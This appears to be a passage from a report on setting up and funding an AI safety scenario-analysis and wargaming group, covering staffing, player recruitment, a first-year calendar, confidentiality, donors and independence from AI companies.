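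Buhl gives six examples of scenarios that might happen within about five years:

- A "warning shot", such as a cyberattack or a sudden loss of jobs, greatly changes which AI policies are politically possible.
- Strong evidence emerges that human-level AGI will arrive within a year.
- The American government becomes unable to regulate advanced AI seriously, perhaps because of a scandal or polarisation.
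- A new country, such as Saudi Arabia, advances quickly towards the frontier.
- A government nationalises AI development or becomes heavily involved in it.
- The United States and China go to war.

These are events rather than complete futures, and several could happen in the same year. They would work poorly as a scenario grid, but they suit a small team because it can analyse one without finishing the other five.

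In the proposed pilot, two people would spend about a month on a report about one scenario, at a cost of only roughly $16,000 in salaries. They would then judge, partly from readers' feedback, whether they were learning anything useful. Buhl writes that it may be preferable to start with simulation exercises alone because of how much time they take. That is actually a reason to start with scenario analysis alone, which is probably what Buhl meant and is what the pilot does.

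#### The case against it

Buhl spent perhaps 20 hours on the research, had no background in scenario analysis, and was only "moderately excited" about the idea. The post lists four objections:

- The people who could run the group best might do more good in direct work on AI governance.
- Others have already done a fair amount of this thinking, so new and well-supported insights may be hard to find.
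- Subject experts and leaders are hard to convene, and the analysis needs the leaders' support to make a difference.
- The group could leak dangerous information, make harmful recommendations or distract people from better work.

The pilot tests the second objection. If two capable people spend a month on a scenario and tell its readers nothing new, they should probably stop. The pilot would also test the third objection if the team asked the heads of five organisations for 45 minutes each and counted how many agreed.

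The first objection is harder to answer because it depends on who applies. A former defence planner who could be running a government's AI office should probably do that instead. But the objection is weaker if the group divides the work, because only one member needs excellent strategic judgment, and others can book rooms and take notes.

#### Did anyone take it up?

Nobody appears to have set up the group Buhl described. The closest match is Convergence Analysis, which launched as an institute with ten staff and a scenario research programme. It grew out of a research collaboration that began in 2017, and it had been building its larger team since 2021, so it is a parallel effort rather than a result of the proposal. RAND's exercises resemble a version for governments that Buhl considered and set aside, partly because other projects already worked in that area.

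Nobody yet seems to be asking safety organisations what they would do in a scenario and comparing the answers, so a new team should probably begin there. Convergence Analysis founded an informal group, the AI Scenarios Network, that already covers some of the coordination. CFG reports that researchers from several organisations met regularly through the network to criticise each other's scenarios.

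### Six jobs

| Job | Main work | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lead analyst | Chooses scenarios, works out responses, writes recommendations | Strategic judgment, knowledge of AI policy, clear writing |
| Game designer | Turns a question into roles, briefings and turns | Experience of making a game that a stranger could run |
| Facilitator | Runs the session, keeps time, draws out quiet players | Ease with senior people, and no visible favourite answer |
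| Subject expert | Checks the scenario and briefs the players | Deep knowledge of one field, and willingness to say "nobody knows" |
| Notetaker | Records decisions, reasons and open questions | Speed, accuracy and enough knowledge to follow the argument |
| Recruiter | Finds players, fills each date, follows up afterwards | Contacts, persistence and tact |

Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with the economic effects of AI, first tried to find most of these skills in one person. It advertised for a *Senior Scenarios Program Manager*, with a January 2026 deadline, to handle workshop design, recruitment, facilitation planning and reports. Applicants needed at least five years' relevant experience, a background in AI, economics or technology policy, and practice in facilitating for senior audiences. Scenario planning experience was only "preferred". These priorities seem right, because managing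 a room full of senior economists takes longer to learn than building a scenario grid, which a good analyst can pick up in a week.

An outside agency was to handle the logistics. By June, Windfall Trust was also advertising for an *Events Producer* to work at least four days a week managing venues, budgets, materials and participants' arrangements. Any group that holds events in several cities should expect to need this second person.

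For junior analysts, general ability may matter more than expertise. The AI Futures Project looks for fellows who reason and write well, learn quickly and can do research on their own. It considers substantial knowledge of a relevant field important but doesn't require it. Fellows can work on improving its tabletop exercise, which is a sensible way for a new designer to learn.

Subject experts are the easiest people to bring in from outside for a single project. A group needs a virologist for one scenario and a specialist in Chinese politics for the next, and could not employ them all. OpAnalytics, which publishes guidance on seminar wargames, also suggests adding experts on particular regions and systems to the core team.

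#### Facilitators and software

*Intelligence Rising* trains its own facilitators. The charity behind it, Technology Strategy Roleplay, doesn't pay them for the training, according to its volunteer form, the *Contributor Expression of Interest for Intelligence Rising*. Unpaid training probably favours people who already have secure jobs or strong views about AI risk, which is a drawback because facilitators have so much influence over what happens in a game.

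Software can help a less experienced person run a session, but *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) warns of an "illusion of coverage", in which a facilitator follows the software and misses what is happening in the room. For example, the screen may show that every team has submitted an answer even though one loud player wrote them all. A candidate facilitator should therefore run a 20-minute trial session in which one volunteer talks too much and another says nothing.

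Organisers are also trying to replace some staff with AI. According to a contract notice on FedOps, a NATO command plans to ask companies for a system that uses language models to produce materials and play roles in cyber exercises, with as little human support as possible. Drafting mock news reports and staff papers is a good use of AI for a small group, since someone can check them before the session.

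#### Notetakers

The number of notetakers depends on how many conversations take place at once. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Preparing for the Game* recommends placing observers with each team, because teams may plan behind closed doors. It also recommends recording the referees' decisions and their reasons. RAND's format needs only one notetaker because everyone sits at one table. A game with four teams and a referee could need five.

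The school also advises setting aside time to train notetakers. An easy method is to have two of them write up the same recorded discussion and compare their notes. If one wrote "the group wanted to call Beijing" and the other wrote that two people wanted to and three were silent, they need to agree before the first session on what counts as a group's view.

Players also raise good ideas that don't fit the session. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), which reports on a pilot workshop about governing complex AI systems, found guided debriefings useful for recording these ideas and suggests that future exercises have a dedicated way to capture them. A separate page in the notes is enough.

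The same workshop found that discussions sometimes wandered or stayed abstract when participants from different fields lacked shared background knowledge. It suggested providing more thorough reading materials or holding an introductory session. Busy officials are unlikely to do the reading, so the introduction usually has to take place during the meeting.

### Recruiting players

Smith and colleagues report that RAND scheduled its exercises only for dates when it was confident of getting at least ten players with varied professional backgrounds. This is a good rule because cancelling on a deputy minister uses up goodwill that the group will need later. But RAND could meet the minimum with its own staff and other analysts. In the third run of *Robot Insurgency*, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and only one was a current or former official. A group that wants to learn how officials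 think should set a separate minimum for them, such as five.

Some people who accept won't come. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of turning up, independently of the others:

| Acceptances | Chance that at least ten come |
|---|---|
| 12 | 56% |
| 14 | 87% |
| 16 | 97% |

RAND's format takes up to 16 players, so the organiser can safely accept that many. Assuming that officials will drop out independently of one another is optimistic, since a real emergency would keep most of them away on the same afternoon. Mixing players from several ministries, companies and universities reduces that risk.

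Leaders are the hardest to get. OpAnalytics suggests that a busy chief executive or commander nominate a spokesman with the authority to give direction and provide resources. A spokesman works for planning an exercise, but less well for playing in one if the aim is to see how the leader reacts under pressure.

Still, leaders do attend some events. On 29 and 30 July 2026, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to plan for two very different economic futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. Partnership on AI, which had already worked in the field for years, organised the workshop with Windfall Trust. A new group without such a reputation would do better to ask for less time, or to run its exercise at a meeting the leaders already plan to attend.

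### An existing organisation or a new one?

Buhl thought the project could easily run inside an existing organisation, and that this would probably have benefits. The host already has a payroll, a legal department and a name that officials recognise. The team can start its pilot within weeks. If the pilot fails, the staff can go back to other work.

The main danger is that the host uses the scenario staff for other work too early. Scenario analysis rarely has an urgent deadline, so the host is likely to borrow its staff when, for example, a consultation on a new law is about to close. The host's known positions may also be a problem. Buhl wanted team members whom others trusted and saw as relatively neutral, and an organisation that campaigns for a pause in AI development would struggle to persuade AI companies to describe their emergency plans.

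A new organisation can avoid both problems, but it needs a founder. Buhl gives the example of ALERT, a proposed team of reservists for major emergencies, which searched for a founder in 2022 and never launched.

Two organisations that lasted began as projects. Convergence Analysis was a collaboration for years before it launched as an institute. Designers who had been running AI exercises since 2017 created Technology Strategy Roleplay in 2022 to manage the contractors for *Intelligence Rising*, according to the organisation's *Senior Events Associate*. Two surviving organisations are too few to establish a rule, but a group that starts inside a host and separates later loses less if the idea fails. The host should promise in writing how many days a week staff will have for scenario work.

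### How long real projects took

Outside review took CFG at least seven months from the first draft, according to its published timeline, although most of that time was probably spent waiting. Staff began inviting experts in July and August 2024, sent them a first draft in September and held feedback sessions in November. Some experts couldn't attend, so CFG collected their written comments and held separate calls with them between January and April 2025. A few others had agreed to take part but couldn't stay involved throughout. A team can shorten the review by agreeing dates with reviewers before it starts writing.

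Repeating an exercise is faster than creating one. RAND ran *Robot Insurgency* four times in two months, and Girven counts 52 exercises in about a year, or one a week. Each run needs a facilitator, an expert and a notetaker for two hours. The 52 runs therefore add up to 312 staff hours, so nearly all the work must be in designing the scenarios, finding players and analysing the notes.

*Intelligence Rising* shows the same pattern. After the five-day design sprint in Oxford, the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied averaged under five hours each. All 43 games, spread over four years, add up to about 25 eight-hour days of play. A budget that covers only the days of play will miss most of the cost.

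### A first-year calendar for two people

The first-year plan that accompanies Buhl's proposal, *Scenario analysis group for AI safety strategy*, has a director, two researchers and an operations specialist, who would hold three events for 30 people each. The illustrative calendar below is for half that staff. It replaces the large events with six two-hour sessions for about 12 people each, so the number of places falls from 90 to 72. It makes these assumptions:

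- An analyst and a designer who can also facilitate start on the same day. Each works 220 days a year, which gives 440 person-days.
- A host organisation provides payroll, computers and a meeting room.
- The pilot takes both of them a month, or 36 person-days. Each later scenario takes 24, because they already have a method and contacts.
- Each run of the exercise takes seven person-days: three for recruiting, one for preparation, one for the session and two for the notes.
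- One person in three accepts an invitation, and each invitation takes half an hour, including reminders. Getting 14 acceptances then takes 42 invitations, or 21 hours, which is three seven-hour days.
- Outside experts give the briefings and review drafts. Their time is not in the total.

| Month | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot: analyse one scenario and write a report | 36 |
| 2 | Discuss the report with five organisations, then stop or continue | 6 |
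| 2–4 | Write three more scenarios | 72 |
| 5–6 | Design, test and rehearse one exercise | 50 |
| 7–9 | Run the exercise six times | 42 |
| 7–9 | Compare plans across the four scenarios | 30 |
| 10–11 | Write up the results | 39 |
| 11–12 | Outside review and revision | 20 |
| 12 | Follow-up interviews, then stop or continue | 20 |
| 6, 9 and 12 | Update the scenarios, five days each time | 15 |
| 2–12 | Administration, management and training | 66 |
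| 2–12 | Reserve | 44 |
| | **Total** | **440** |

The six runs take less than a tenth of the year and produce 12 hours of play. Matching RAND's pace of 52 runs would take 364 person-days under the same assumptions and leave almost no time to write scenarios or learn from the results.

The 50 days for design allow time for testing. *Basic Analytic Wargaming Course*, by Appleget, Burks and Cameron, includes repeated playtests, a blind playtest and a full dress rehearsal before a game's first real session. In a blind playtest, people who had no part in the design try to use the game as written, which is the best way to find out whether a briefing makes sense only to its author. The designer should also send the first invitations in month 5, because officials' diaries fill up weeks ahead.

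With only two staff, one facilitates and the other takes notes, and they should swap after three runs. If we assume the earlier example's invented correlation of 0.2 between runs by the same facilitator, six runs by one person contain as much information as three independent runs. If each person facilitates three, the six runs are equivalent to about 4.3 independent runs.

#### When the estimates are wrong

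If only one person in six accepts an invitation, each run needs 84 invitations and takes ten person-days instead of seven, which adds 18 days over six runs. If each later scenario takes as long as the pilot did, that adds 36 days. The reserve of 44 days covers either overrun but not the 54 days needed if both happen, in which case the team should drop a scenario. The team will be tempted to take the time from the write-up or the follow-up interviews instead, because nobody outside the team is waiting for those.

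#### Two decisions to stop or continue

Before the pilot starts, the team should write down its criteria for continuing afterwards. For example, the team might continue only if the heads of at least three of the five organisations gave time to the pilot and at least two named something they would now do differently.

The decision in month 12 is harder because the evidence is incomplete. The last exercises took place in month 9, and an official can't do much to change a ministry's plan in three months. Six-month follow-up interviews would fall between months 13 and 15. The host could therefore keep one person on part-time until the interviews are complete, and commit to a second full year only if they show that plans changed. The host can judge the pilot report sooner because readers will have had about ten months to act on it.

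### How often to revise scenarios

CFG warns that even one or two months can substantially change where AI seems to be heading. Its structured feedback sessions took place in November 2024, so the experts could not comment on DeepSeek's strong models or the AI Action Summit early the next year. No small team can rewrite all its scenarios that often. In the calendar above, even rewriting four scenarios twice a year, at 24 person-days per rewrite, would take 192 person-days, well over half of the 330 left after administration and reserve.

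A team can spend less time updating scenarios by putting the facts about current AI, such as what the best models can do and which company leads, on a single page that all the scenarios share. Someone checks the page and the signposts every month, which takes an hour or two. The team updates dates and details every quarter. It rewrites a scenario only when an event would change which plan does best in it, or when the scenario has already happened.

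The AI Futures Project's exercise has changed in this way. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, a 2025 session hosted by Parzival, players started in May 2027. A later session listed by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028, when a company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. The start moved eight months later, but the exercise still begins just before AI progress speeds up. Organisers can move a date like this in an afternoon if events in the story are dated in months from the milestone.

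A team should not revise a scenario in the middle of a series of runs unless a major event makes the old version absurd. If the first three groups play one version and the next three play another, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the groups or the text. If the team does have to revise, it should give the new version its own number and report the two sets of results separately.

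Some changes should also alter the order in which a group analyses scenarios. In one of Buhl's six scenarios, strong evidence emerges that AGI will arrive within a year. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. Many people dispute those forecasts, but a group starting today should probably analyse Buhl's scenario first, because a report on it in month 10 could come too late.

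### Sensitive information

Scenario groups handle two kinds of secrets: what people said, and what could help someone do harm.

Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. In its report on *Robot Insurgency*, RAND describes players only by category, such as former officials or senior analysts. In a small group, even a category can identify someone. The third session had only one current or former official, so attributing a remark to "an official in the third session" would identify that person to everyone who was there. The notetaker should record fictional roles instead of names, and the report should combine the sessions when it describes what officials thought.

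Dangerous details are easier to leave out at the start than to remove later. Players in a pandemic exercise need to know how fast the virus spreads and whether a vaccine exists, but not how anyone made the virus. In a cyberattack exercise, the writers can state that hackers reached the water system without naming a real weakness. A biosecurity or security specialist should read the scenario before anyone else does, because the team can't control a draft once it has gone to 20 reviewers.

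The results can be sensitive even when the scenario isn't. An attacker would be interested to learn, for example, that six groups of officials all found that a ministry has no working backup for its telephone network. The team can publish the general lesson, that governments should test their backup communications, and give the details only to the ministry. The team and the ministry should agree on this arrangement before the first session, including who decides what to publish and how long the ministry has to object, because otherwise an embarrassed official can call any criticism a security risk.

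AI transcription saves a notetaker hours, but it may send an official's frank remarks to an outside company. The organisers should tell players in the invitation whether they will record the session, where they will store the notes and when they will delete them. Some officials will decline because of this, and the team should count them among the one in five who don't turn up.

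## Funding scenario work and keeping it independent

In the Rethink Priorities proposal, Buhl suspects that scenario analysis is an undersupplied public good, because the whole AI safety field benefits from it and so no single organisation pays for enough.

### The public-good argument

Suppose a report costs $16,000, about the price of Buhl's pilot, and is worth $3,000 to each of ten organisations. Its total value is $30,000, so it is worth writing. But an organisation that paid for it alone would lose $13,000, so each would rather wait for another to pay. A conditional pledge could help, with each organisation promising $1,600 and paying only if all ten sign. No organisation then risks paying alone, though one might still refuse in the hope that the other nine will cover its share.

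The argument applies better to written scenarios than to games. Anyone can read a published scenario, but only participants can practise in a game, so an organiser can charge for seats. If Buhl is right, clients should pay for some games, while written scenarios should depend on donors and governments.

Most of the traceable money for scenario work since 2023 came from donors and governments, who often pay for public goods, so the growth in that work is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. AI companies also pay for exercises, but they keep the results private. There is also some direct evidence that the benefits spread. CFG drew on Convergence Analysis's scenario research for its own scenarios, and CFG's staff got free criticism through the network Convergence had founded.

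Growth doesn't show whether there is now enough of this work. The clearest gaps are in work that brings its authors little attention, such as comparing findings across RAND's exercises or running a shared test of what players learn.

A sceptic could reply that organisations don't pay for scenario analysis because it isn't worth much to them. A conditional pledge would help to test this, because it removes the risk of paying alone. If ten organisations that say they want a report won't promise $1,600 each, they probably don't value it much.

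### Donations

RAND pays for its AGI centre from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The public figures cover RAND as a whole. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, of which 71 percent came from federal agencies and 19 percent from contributions and foundations. Donors of at least $100,000 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a trust acting on the advice of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

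Grant databases give more detail, but not about the AGI centre, so the gifts they list can't be added up to give its budget. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a $10.5 million gift, which RAND's president divided among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and other initiatives. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes a $2.5 million gift to similar programmes in May 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists another $6 million for a different RAND centre.

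The AI Futures Project names five staff on its website and accepts donations from the public. A wiki page on the AI Futures Project says that it received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn. The fund's own figure is about 25 times as large. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $2,035,000 in general support:

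- $95,000 that the fund had already awarded as an early grant
- $500,000 that depended on matching donations from others
- the remaining $1,440,000

The wiki also reports the $1.44 million, as a separate grant. It links the $80,000 to a list of "Further Opportunities", where the fund names groups it would support with more money. The 2025 list, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), gives $20,000 and $220,000 for the project, depending on how much extra money was available. These amounts are not grants, and even the $2,035,000 is a recommendation that might not be paid in full.

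The wiki also reports $3.05 million from private donors in September 2025. A prospective donor should check that figure against the project's tax return.

### Client fees

Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. The share rose from 3 of 13 games in 2020 and 2021 to 11 of 15 from January 2023 to July 2024. Universities, other training courses and student groups bought 14 of the 22. These clients were mainly buying teaching, which benefits the participants, as we would expect from the public-good argument.

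The fees were nowhere near enough to support the organisation. This table combines the accounts of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, with later figures from the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, its entry in the official register:

| | 18 months to 5 April 2024 | Year to 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £231,685 | £306,497 |
| Income from charitable activities, including client fees | £8,745 | Not given in the register |
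| Spending | £192,548 | £220,105 |
| Surplus | £39,137 | £86,392 |

In the first period, fees from charitable activities made up less than 4 percent of the charity's income. About £150,000 of the donations was for a documentary film, and the charity passed that money to the film's producers. It spent about £42,500 on everything else, and the fees covered about a fifth of that.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list ten paid games from the charity's registration in November 2022 to April 2024. If all ten clients paid the charity, the average fee was about £875. The fee would have had to average about £4,250 to cover the charity's spending of £42,500. Part of that spending went on setting up the charity, so an established group might need a lower fee. But facilitators often worked without pay even when the client paid, and a group that has to pay them every time would need a higher one.

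The charity aims to become financially self-sufficient. Higher fees would help, but they could also push the game further towards universities and companies with training budgets. A sensible compromise is to charge those clients the full cost and use donations to cover groups that can't pay, such as small charities.

The charity is also very small. Its register entry for 2025 lists three trustees and two volunteers. A chief operating officer joined in 2023, and the charity hires facilitators and other contractors when it needs them.

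### Public budgets

Taxes are a natural way to pay for a public good, because everyone who uses it has to contribute. A government foresight unit such as Policy Horizons Canada can also publish scenarios without finding a client for each one. But its budget covers many subjects, so planners could learn little from the total about what its AI scenarios cost. Governments could help other planners by publishing how many working days each set of scenarios took.

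The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) was willing to publish an alarming scenario. In *Take-Off*, one of its five scenarios for 2030, misaligned AI poses severe risks while developers neglect safety in a race. Officials would probably find it harder to publish a scenario in which their own minister causes the crisis. An outside institute with a contract that guarantees publication could do that more easily.

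Public funding can end after an election, and a new government may want different scenarios. A foresight unit can reduce this risk by publishing its method and data so that a university or think tank could continue the work.

### Projects that failed or changed

#### ALERT

The reserve team ALERT failed even though it had money. *Case for emergency response teams* proposed recruiting 30 to 50 people who could leave their normal work at two days' notice and would practise in a yearly wargame. When ALERT advertised for a director, it had full funding for the post, a British charity that had agreed to sponsor it, and a longlist of reservists. The money went instead to Dendritic, which planned to work on early warning and emergency capacity for biological risks.

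*ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, a later attempt to revive the idea, says that the people who took it up "have each given up", and blames execution rather than a lack of theory. Buhl mentions that a reserve team may need a track record before anyone trusts it in a crisis, and that it is hard to define the event that should activate it. A director would also have to keep busy people committed through long periods in which nothing happens, and donor funding can't make that job attractive.

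Part of the idea survived in *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024), which sought money in November 2024 for a team that combines forecasting with emergency response. This design seems better because forecasters have useful work between emergencies and can build a public record.

#### Convergence Analysis and the Transformative Futures Institute

Convergence Analysis kept operating, but its work broadened. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes a team of nine that published 20 articles on understanding and governing advanced AI. The team also organised Threshold 2030, a conference on AI's economic effects, and advised American and European regulators. Convergence says that its advice informed a proposed American reporting rule for AI developers and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included some of its recommendations.

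These are the group's own claims, and they concern ordinary policy advice more than scenario analysis. Advice on a draft rule can show results within months, while a strategy tested across many futures may take years to prove useful. A group that has to impress donors every year will probably shift towards short-term advice. Funders who want long-term strategy should offer multi-year grants and agree at the start which parts of the strategy they expect to see.

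In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $66,000 for another project, Modeling Cooperation, with Convergence as the receiving charity. The fund's published list includes nothing for Convergence's own work, though Convergence may not have applied.

Buhl listed the Transformative Futures Institute as planning AI scenario analysis for governments, and Gruetzemacher still gave it as an affiliation in the 2024 study of Intelligence Rising. But there appears to be little public record of what became of the government programme. Funders could prevent such gaps by asking every group for a one-page closing report, including on projects that never started.

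### Donors who share one view

Tallinn was the only funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which recommended $34.3 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 recipients and puts 86 percent of the money in AI. Besides the AI Futures Project, they include several organisations whose work planners might use to check its scenarios:

| Recipient | Recommended | Relevant work |
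|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | Research agenda that favours a halt |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Research on AI and security |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | Public forecasting platform |
| METR | $548,000 | Measurements of AI capabilities |

A planner who finds these groups agreeing should remember that they share a donor.

Donors can distort a field just by choosing which groups to fund. Suppose ten equally good groups write scenarios, and five of them expect AGI within ten years. If a donor funds only those five, every funded report can be honest, but readers will still see all five predict AGI within ten years. A rule that donors may not influence findings would not prevent this.

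The problem is hard to avoid, because people who think AI is harmless have little reason to pay for preparations against it. There is some evidence that the AI Futures Project doesn't write to please worried donors. During 2025, the year of the large grant recommendation, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for AGI later.

The people who recommend grants belong to the same circles as the people who apply for them. The fund names nine of its twelve evaluators for 2025, and the AI Futures Project thanks two of them, Malo Bourgon and Zvi Mowshowitz, for reviewing *AI 2027*. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since anyone qualified to judge the project has probably read its work. The fund could still ask at least one evaluator without such a connection to assess each large grant.

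Government funding brings its own bias. American defence and security agencies supply about half of RAND's revenue and have an interest in rivalry with China. Gifts to the AGI centre may give it more freedom to study other questions.

Donors can also affect how dramatic a game is. Technology Strategy Roleplay planned three "high-stakes" games to support the documentary. A film needs conflict and surprising decisions, but a researcher may learn more from an uneventful game in which a treaty works. Designers should keep games made for an audience separate from those they use as evidence.

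### Independence from AI companies

Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, shows why. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Even if OpenAI never misused its access, outsiders had less reason to trust o3's score.

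The same problem can arise in a game. AI companies paid for two of their four Intelligence Rising sessions. A facilitator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to rule that the client's safety plan failed. Companies that run crisis exercises about themselves have even more control, because they choose the scenario and decide whether to share the result. An outside referee and an agreement to publish the main lessons would help, though a company could still refuse to test its weakest point.

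Investments create subtler conflicts. According to the AI Futures Project's website, its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. According to the wiki, the fund invested early in Anthropic, and Vollmer left the project's staff list in January 2026. An AI investor might gain from forecasts that make the technology sound powerful, though the industry-wide pause the project now calls for would probably hurt such an investment. The project was right to mention the fund on its website, and it would be better to list relevant investments too.

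Forecasters who keep completely separate from AI companies will also know less. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies have the best data on how far AI automates AI research. But forecasters who depend on the companies' permission may become cautious about criticizing them. The review suggests that companies could share data through a trusted consortium. The consortium would need the power to publish findings that a member dislikes, or it might become cautious too.

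This advice may be right, but RAND also has a stake in it. The review recommends that governments and donors expand independent evaluation, and it names RAND among the organisations that already do some of this work, so RAND could benefit.

### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosing donors is the easiest way to safeguard a scenario group's independence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount it recommends for each group. RAND names its large donors but doesn't say how much each gave or which centre received the money. A scenario group should list its largest donors, with amounts, at the front of each report, because few readers will look for them elsewhere.

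Many institutes, including RAND, promise that donors can't influence their findings. The *Funding Policy* of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also explains how the centre chooses its subjects. It draws them from policymakers' questions and from gaps its own staff have noticed. This offers some protection against donors choosing the topics, although staff may still avoid subjects that would annoy donors.

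Matching pledges can bring in new donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses them partly to make groups less dependent on its own recommendations. But new donors add little independence of thought if they share the original funder's views. A funder worried about this could offer a higher matching rate for money from a government, a university or a foundation outside the AI safety field.

Funders could also pay for criticism. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside 5 percent of its recommendation to the AI Futures Project for critics, they would have about $100,000, enough for six reviews the size of Buhl's pilot. Someone outside the project should choose the critics and judge their work. The project's bounties for errors and rival scenarios lack this protection because the project decides which entries win.

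A group is more independent if it can afford to lose its largest donor. Technology Strategy Roleplay's policy is to hold reserves worth three to six months of spending. Its two surpluses add up to about £125,500, or almost seven months of spending at the 2025 rate, if none of that money is earmarked. With reserves that large, a group can publish a scenario its main donor dislikes and, if the donor leaves, still have time to find a new one.
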